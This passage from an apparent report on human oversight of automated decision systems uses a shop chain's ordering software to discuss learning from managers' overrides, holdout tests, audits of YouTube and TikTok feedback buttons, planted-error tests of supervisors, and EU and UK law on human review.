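A system trained on managers' decisions can also learn their biases. Zara's managers cut prices to clear the shelves, so a system trained on their prices would have learned to do that too. The managers would then have accepted more of its recommendations, and the company might have mistaken this for progress. At a minimum, the log should distinguish orders the manager changed, orders she opened and left alone, and orders she never opened, because she made no judgment about the last group.

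Third, developers can treat overrides as noisy labels. If two-thirds of her changes are right, they can give her figures limited weight, or correct for her error rate as they would for mistaken clicks. They need some orders with known outcomes to estimate that rate. The rate probably varies between overrides, although developers usually assume it is constant. A change she makes after a phone call from a shop may be right 95% of the time and one based on a hunch 20%, so a single rate gives too little weight to changes based on calls and too much to hunches.

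The most ambitious option is for the system to learn when a particular supervisor adds information. Kosan, He and colleagues (2023), in *AI Decision Systems with Feedback Loop Active Learner*, designed software that has a reviewer give the right decision for each case and say whether the case is within their expertise or interest. The software uses the second answer to choose which cases to send that reviewer next. It did better than three simpler methods in a test on records of server failures. However, the reviewers were simulated using the dataset's correct labels, so the test doesn't show whether real people know the limits of their expertise.

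Agreement between experts is another possible sign that their decisions carry information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using human decisions as labels in cases where experts consistently agree, which also fills in some missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combined such labels with recorded outcomes. In simulations where outcomes existed only for cases that people had chosen to investigate, as at a child-welfare hotline, the combination did best except in the method's known failure mode. The approach requires agreement to come from expertise, because managers who all learned the job from the same forecasts can agree on orders that are wrong.

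What developers learn about a supervisor can also go out of date when they release a new version of the system. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's past decisions without recommendations don't show how they will respond to recommendations, and that their responses may change when the recommendations do. If the new version accounts for office closures, the manager's previously useful cuts near offices may become harmful, because she would be counting the closures twice.

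Recording the reason for an override is often better than interpreting the changed quantity. If a manager cuts an order because an office closed, adding the closure to the system's inputs lets the system reduce orders for other affected products and restore them if the office reopens.

### Holdouts and off-policy evaluation

A randomised holdout is the most direct way to recover a missing comparison. The chain picks a small random share of overrides and sends the original orders anyway, as Zalando did when it blocked price overrides. Holding back 10% of 150 overrides gives 15 cases an evening, or 300 in 20 evenings. If 20% of the original orders prove right, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The manager's 150 changes produce a net gain of 70 right orders, so the holdout loses about seven an evening. The chain could exempt orders where an error would be serious, such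 as infant formula, but the results would then not cover those orders.

A holdout tests what the chain is doing now. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how a different one would have done. It keeps the cases in which the order sent happens to match the new policy, and applies the propensity weights described earlier:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = \pi(x_i)\}}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

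Here $a_i$ is the order that went out, $x_i$ the information available, $\pi(x_i)$ the order the new policy would have sent, $r_i$ the result, and $p$ the old policy's probability of sending the order that went out.

Suppose software has been ordering 20 yoghurts with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, and has produced these records:

| Shops | Orders of 20 | Average profit | Orders of 30 | Average profit |
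| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near schools | 400 | £10 | 100 | £14 |
| Elsewhere | 400 | £10 | 100 | £7 |

The chain is considering a policy of ordering 30 near schools and 20 elsewhere. The matching records are the 100 orders at £14, each weighted 5, and the 400 at £10, each weighted 1.25. The estimate is (7,000 + 5,000) ÷ 1,000 = £12 per order, compared with £10.10 under the old policy. A plain average of the 500 matching records would give £10.80, because too few of them come from near schools.

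The calculation is reliable because the software chose at random, with known probabilities. A manager's overrides have no such probabilities. If she always changes the order on festival days, the original order has a propensity of zero on those days, so weighting fails. She may also act on a phone call that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers had unrecorded information, the data may give only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. A single figure is possible only if the recorded data account for which cases have outcomes and every kind of case has some chance of having one.

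### When the supervisor changes too

A holdout that lasts a few weeks doesn't show how months of work with a system change the person supervising it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects at a given time:

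- the global effect compares people who have always had assistance with people who have never had it
- the immediate effect compares people who get assistance for the first time with people who have never had it
- the habituation effect compares people who have always had assistance with people who get it for the first time
- the skilling effect compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it

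The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a tool adds 8 percentage points to accuracy on first use and habituation takes away 10, the tool would look helpful in a short trial but eventually lower accuracy by 2 points. A negative skilling effect means people have lost skill, as may have happened at the Polish colonoscopy centres.

Many trials toss a coin for each case to decide whether to show the recommendation. People in such a trial see only some of the recommendations, so they habituate less than they would in normal use. In a simple model of growing automation bias, Wang and Baiocchi calculate that the trial's estimate of the global effect is eventually off by

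$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta$$

where p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the algorithm's accuracy and β is how much habituation raises the rate at which people agree with it. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 points. Automation bias improves decisions in this case because the algorithm is usually right. If drift reduced its accuracy to 40%, the same habit would make decisions worse, and the trial would make the tool look 2 points better than it is.

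One paper proposes a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always have assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This separates all four effects but needs many participants. In the automation-bias simulations, the trial needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than coin tosses when β was 0.2, and 833 when β was 0.1. A chain with ten managers has too few to run such a trial. The analysis also assumes that a person makes every decision and that nobody retrains the algorithm during the trial. When a system learns from overrides, the person and the algorithm change together, a problem the paper leaves to future research.

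### Whether users' corrections take effect

A shop manager's override changes tonight's order whether or not the system learns from it. But viewers who press "Not interested" on a video service mostly want to change future recommendations, so the button helps them only if the system learns from it.

Mozilla's 2022 audit of YouTube's feedback buttons, *Does This Button Work?*, drew on data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs, each containing a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, and a model trained on their judgments assessed the remaining pairs.

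"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of recommendations that were too similar to a rejected video, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reports YouTube's objection that the controls act on a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. This objection is partly fair, but even "Don't recommend channel" only reduced recommendations from the rejected channel from about 0.4% to 0.1% of the total, although some volunteers may have kept watching that channel.

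*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), a second audit with data from August 2022, found a much larger effect. It used automated accounts that watched 40 videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of that topic. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but no method significantly reduced those that appear beside a video. The two audits are compatible if persistence matters, because the automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching similar videos. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

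TikTok's controls worked well in a newer test, but the effect didn't always last. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an account to receive cooking videos and copied its viewing history to other accounts so they all started from the same point. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".

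They then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts went back to watching the topic after rejecting it for 200 videos. They counted a relapse when an account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 trials when the accounts had rejected the topic by skipping, and in 5 of 15 when they had used "Not Interested". Watching again is evidence of renewed interest, so a relapse isn't necessarily a fault, but it is more worrying for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few videos in a weak moment. These trials can't measure how often that happens to real people, because they used automated accounts and real people also like, share and follow.

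People also send corrections that a system may not recognise. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 user study, lists nine kinds of ordinary behaviour that people used deliberately to steer their feeds, besides six explicit controls. A skipped video can therefore be a correction or just a sign that the viewer is in a hurry, and the two look the same in the data.

The chain can audit its own system more easily than outsiders can audit YouTube. A month after the manager first cut the sandwich order for the shop beside the closed office, and after at least one round of retraining, the chain can check what the system proposes at 16:00, before she changes anything. If it still proposes 25 sandwiches, the system has learned nothing from her overrides, although they have protected the shop every evening.

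## Giving the supervisor authority, time and a test

The manager could protect the shop beside the closed office because she had two hours, a phone and the power to change an order. If she had lacked any one of these, the chain would have sent out 25 unneeded sandwiches even with a person on the loop. An organisation that relies on a supervisor therefore has to give that person the means to act, and then check that the supervision works.

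### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a supervisor is effective if and only if he or she has all of the following:

- causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it
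- self-control, the ability to decide on an available action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, a real wish to do what the role requires

A manager lacks causal power if the software sends an order even after she presses "cancel". She lacks epistemic access if she can cancel orders but hasn't heard about the closed office. Sterz and colleagues count boredom as a loss of self-control when a job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. And if her bonus depends only on reducing waste, she may cut orders the shops need, so her intentions don't fit the role.

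Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So a manager with 0.72 seconds per order isn't responsible for the wrong orders she had no chance to read, even if her name is on the list. Gaube and colleagues warn that supervisors can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

The definitions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. This flexibility is reasonable, but a company can't tell from the definitions alone whether its supervisor is good enough.

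### Time, a stop button and a fallback

Causal power depends on time. The veto window has to be long enough for the supervisor to notice problems, judge them and act across the whole queue. If 90 orders have the same two-hour window and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes three hours and the last 30 orders go out unchecked. The chain could call in a second manager on such evenings, or hold orders for long-life products until the morning.

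Some automated actions happen too quickly for a person to veto. A driver can't veto emergency braking in time, for example, but Baum and Laux point out that the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

The manager also needs a way to stop all the orders at once. If a fault corrupts all 10,000 orders and cancelling each one takes five seconds, cancelling them all takes about 14 hours. A single button should replace them with fallback orders, because shops that receive nothing will soon have empty shelves. A set of older orders that the chain has already compared with sales is a safer fallback than last week's orders, which would contain the same fault if it began ten days ago. Staff should practise switching to the fallback before they need it.

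Penalties for overriding can undermine a supervisor's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they expect to struggle to explain the override. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, goes further, arguing that current systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. But some accountability may make supervisors more attentive, and recorded reasons are useful to developers. The chain could ask managers for one line about each override and about each order in a random sample of flagged orders they left alone, so that accepting a recommendation would no longer guarantee avoiding paperwork.

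A badly designed job can also produce too many overrides. Sterz and colleagues mention people who override outputs to feel needed. Conflicting roles are another risk, as when a hiring manager must invite only the strongest candidates and also correct a system that unfairly underrates some of them.

### Layers of oversight in air traffic control

One person can rarely meet all these conditions for every kind of failure, so the framework Gaube and colleagues proposed in 2026 divides oversight into layers. Besides the real-time and systemic layers described earlier, it has a compliance layer, whose staff enforce regulations and contracts. One of its worked examples is air traffic control, where software predicts aircraft paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them.

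In the real-time layer, controllers compare the software's predictions with radar, flight strips (records of each flight) and reports from ground staff. They can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it, ask a pilot or supervisor for confirmation, or temporarily switch off part of the software. Their supervisors watch the workload across the airspace and can merge quiet sectors or split busy ones.

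In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers review error rates and incident reports every week or month, and immediately after a safety incident. They look for drift and for signs that controllers are getting too many alerts. Logs keep intermediate results, such as wind estimates, so the reviewers can trace why a predicted path was wrong. Most organisations often require a software change to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

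Compliance officers check the records against aviation rules. They can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system or a person.

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so switching off the software is not safe in itself. Many organisations keep a basic backup system, equivalent to the chain's older orders, with just enough functions to land every aircraft as soon as possible.

For the shop chain, the manager is the real-time layer, and an analyst who reviews three months of results from all shops could be the systemic layer. The analyst might see that Friday lunch orders have become too large at shops near offices, while the manager might learn from a phone call that people now work from home on Fridays. Each needs a quick way to tell the other. The analyst also needs the authority to have the model retrained, or the manager will have to correct the same 400 orders every week.

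Gaube and colleagues carefully describe how oversight of air traffic control is organised, but they don't measure how many accidents the layers of oversight prevent. Air traffic control also has highly trained staff and strict regulation, which most companies lack. Still, writing down who does what can expose a weakness before anything goes wrong. When the researchers did this for a system that scores job interviews, they found that two designated supervisors might each leave a problem to the other.

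### Three months of oversight work

Good organisation doesn't ensure that supervisors will want to keep doing the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises over 2,493 interactions. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Because the tutors reviewed conversations after they had ended, they could influence only future ones.

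After six weeks, tutors described the work as boring, tedious and tiring. They didn't know whether their feedback had any effect, and they were unsure what counted as good behaviour by the assistant. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it allowed | How tutors responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control |
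| Peer sharing | Discussing a conversation with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Revised assistant | Seeing the assistant change in response to their feedback | Welcome, but it happened only once |
| Save for later | Returning to a conversation | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to seek advice |
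| Student messaging | Writing to the student concerned | Allowed direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |

With the filter, the tutors found the work more stimulating but still doubted that it mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't compensate when a supervisor's corrections don't affect the system's behaviour. This suggests that the chain should tell its manager when developers have used one of her overrides and what changed as a result.

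The study is small, and tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. They received all six changes together, with no comparison group, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors. The study is reasonable evidence about what made this work unpleasant, but not about how to make supervision more accurate.

The tutors also contradicted themselves and one another. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Software can display such disagreements, but someone with authority has to decide how the assistant should behave. The chain likewise has to decide how much waste it will accept to avoid an empty shelf. Until it does, nobody can tell which orders are wrong, so nobody can measure how well the manager finds them.

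### Testing supervision with planted errors

Once the chain has a standard, it can test the manager with planted errors, which are known wrong recommendations that it inserts among the real ones:

1. Each evening, software replaces two of the right orders on her list with wrong ones modelled on past failures.
2. She reviews the list as usual. She knows that the chain runs such tests, but not which orders are planted.
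3. Before 18:00, the software restores the original orders, whether or not she caught the errors.
4. The next morning, she learns which ones she missed.

A separate program should confirm that no planted order remains, because the chain could otherwise send out errors it created itself. Developers also have to keep the planted orders out of the training data.

Airport security has long used this method, under the name threat image projection. Software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was not real. This gives screeners practice at finding things that almost never appear in real bags, and lets their employers record how many of the added images they miss.

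The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the supervisor catches. If the true rate is d and the chain plants n errors, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

For a rate near 50%, 96 planted errors give a margin of error of ten percentage points, which takes 48 evenings at two errors an evening. Halving the margin to five points takes 384 planted errors, or more than half a year of daily tests. When comparing two periods with 96 planted errors in each and rates near 50%, the difference has a margin of about 14 points, so the test can miss a modest decline in attention.

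A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the supervisor's true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound. After 30 planted errors without a miss, her true miss rate could still be about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, she would have to catch 300 in a row.

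The chain can use costs to choose a pass mark. In the earlier example, 14% of flagged orders were wrong, correcting one saved £20 and each check cost £1. Checks pay for themselves only if the manager detects at least 1 ÷ (0.14 × 20) = 36% of the wrong orders she opens. With 96 planted errors, the chain can just about distinguish a manager who detects 50% from one who detects 36%.

The result depends heavily on where the chain plants the errors. If it plants them among the orders the manager opens, the test measures how well she recognises a wrong order. If it plants them among all 10,000 orders before the flagging software runs, the test measures the whole process. The manager in the earlier example, who read 60 of the 575 flags, would score about 50% on the first test but 4% on the second, because she never opened most of the wrong orders.

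The errors also have to resemble those the chain worries about. An order for 90,000 yoghurts can show whether she is paying attention, but testing whether she or the analyst notices drift requires subtler errors, such as 40 slightly oversized lunch orders near offices. For this test, it is more useful to record how many evenings pass before someone reports the pattern.

When she misses a planted error, the chain can look for the cause at three stages that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. The screen may not have shown that the stock count was missing. It may have shown this in small grey type that she overlooked. Or she may have seen the warning and thought it unimportant, which is the only one of the three causes that calls mainly for training.

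Planted errors can make a supervisor look better than she is. They make errors more common, so she may search harder than she would without the tests. Two extra errors matter much more on a list that usually contains none than on one that already contains a dozen. She may also learn to recognise the planted errors if they all follow the same few patterns.

### Why the override rate shows little

Companies can easily count overrides, but the count combines three quantities. If w is the share of reviewed orders that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-override rate, meaning the share of right orders that the supervisor changes, then

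$$\text{override rate} = w\,d + (1-w)\,f$$

Very different kinds of supervision can therefore produce the same override rate. In the table, each manager reviews 100 orders.

| Manager | Wrong orders | Wrong orders changed | Right orders changed | Override rate | Detection rate | False-override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Ben | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
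| Ana, after drift | 40 | 18 | 2 | 20% | 45% | 3% |

Ben does no better than someone who picks 20 orders at random. After drift, the number of wrong orders that Ana misses rises from 4 to 22, but her override rate stays the same. A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the manager may have stopped reading.

Planted errors can be used to estimate d, the share of wrong orders a manager catches, but not f, the share of right orders she changes. A manager who changed every order would catch every planted error. To estimate f, the chain needs to know how many right orders she changed, which it can learn from the randomised holdout described earlier, and how many she reviewed and left alone. Setting a target for the override rate would make matters worse, because a manager can meet it by changing right orders or ignoring wrong ones.

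### What European and British law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
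- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must give supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems within products that EU safety law already regulates. A system that ranks job candidates would probably be high-risk, but one that orders sandwiches almost certainly would not.

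Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely addresses intentions. They also point out that it refers to understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap is significant because a missing stock count or an old weather forecast may be the only sign that a recommendation is wrong.

Article 14 also does not set a detection rate or say how to test a supervisor. Technical standards should add detail, and the delay gives the standards committee time to write them. Providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Sterz and colleagues note that courts may still have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

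Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* lists the exceptions, which are decisions needed for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

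In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 can therefore still apply even when a lender's employee signs each refusal.

Baum and Laux observe that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 calls for something closer to a human on the loop. An organisation could therefore satisfy one article and breach the other. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants a day unless an employee intervenes within two hours, and the employee has time to examine only ten of them. A good stop button and good training might satisfy Article 14, but the other 990 refusals still look like solely automated decisions under Article 22.

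The UK loosened its version of these rules in 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Computer Weekly's description of the bill, the main change is that organisations may make more solely automated decisions, provided that the people affected can comment on a decision, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that under UK data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty that organisations must carry out.

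In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports the committee's view that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make the human role meaningful. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available. These recommendations do not change the current law.

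### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, Ben Green argues, according to Crick's summary, that the policies often assign people tasks they can't reliably perform. The policies may then give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems, because a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

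Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony that organisations often introduce a system because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then appoint those experts to catch its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be premature to give up on oversight before defining what makes it effective. People do sometimes catch a system's errors, as the call workers in Allegheny County did when the risk scores were wrong. On this view, when oversight fails, it is often because the supervisor lacked information, time or power, which an organisation can supply. But this does not justify a law that merely requires someone to be present, and Sterz and colleagues themselves warn against writing effective oversight into regulations without a clear idea of what it means.

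Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, instead argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people. Professionals learn to judge a system's output by talking to colleagues, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect. Banks worries that a confident recommendation may discourage them from asking a colleague for advice. This is a theoretical argument, not a tested method, but it fits the example of the shop manager, whose most valuable overrides begin with a phone call.

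These replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and testing supervisors with planted errors is one way to provide it. If supervisors fail the test even with enough time and information, the organisation should restrict or withdraw the system instead of requiring another sign-off. Passing the test answers only part of the objection, because a supervisor might catch 90% of the cases in which software misjudges a job applicant's recorded interview, and it could still be wrong to score applicants that way. Whether to use such scoring is a decision for the employer, the developer and the regulator, and a supervisor who reviews one applicant at a time has no power to make it.
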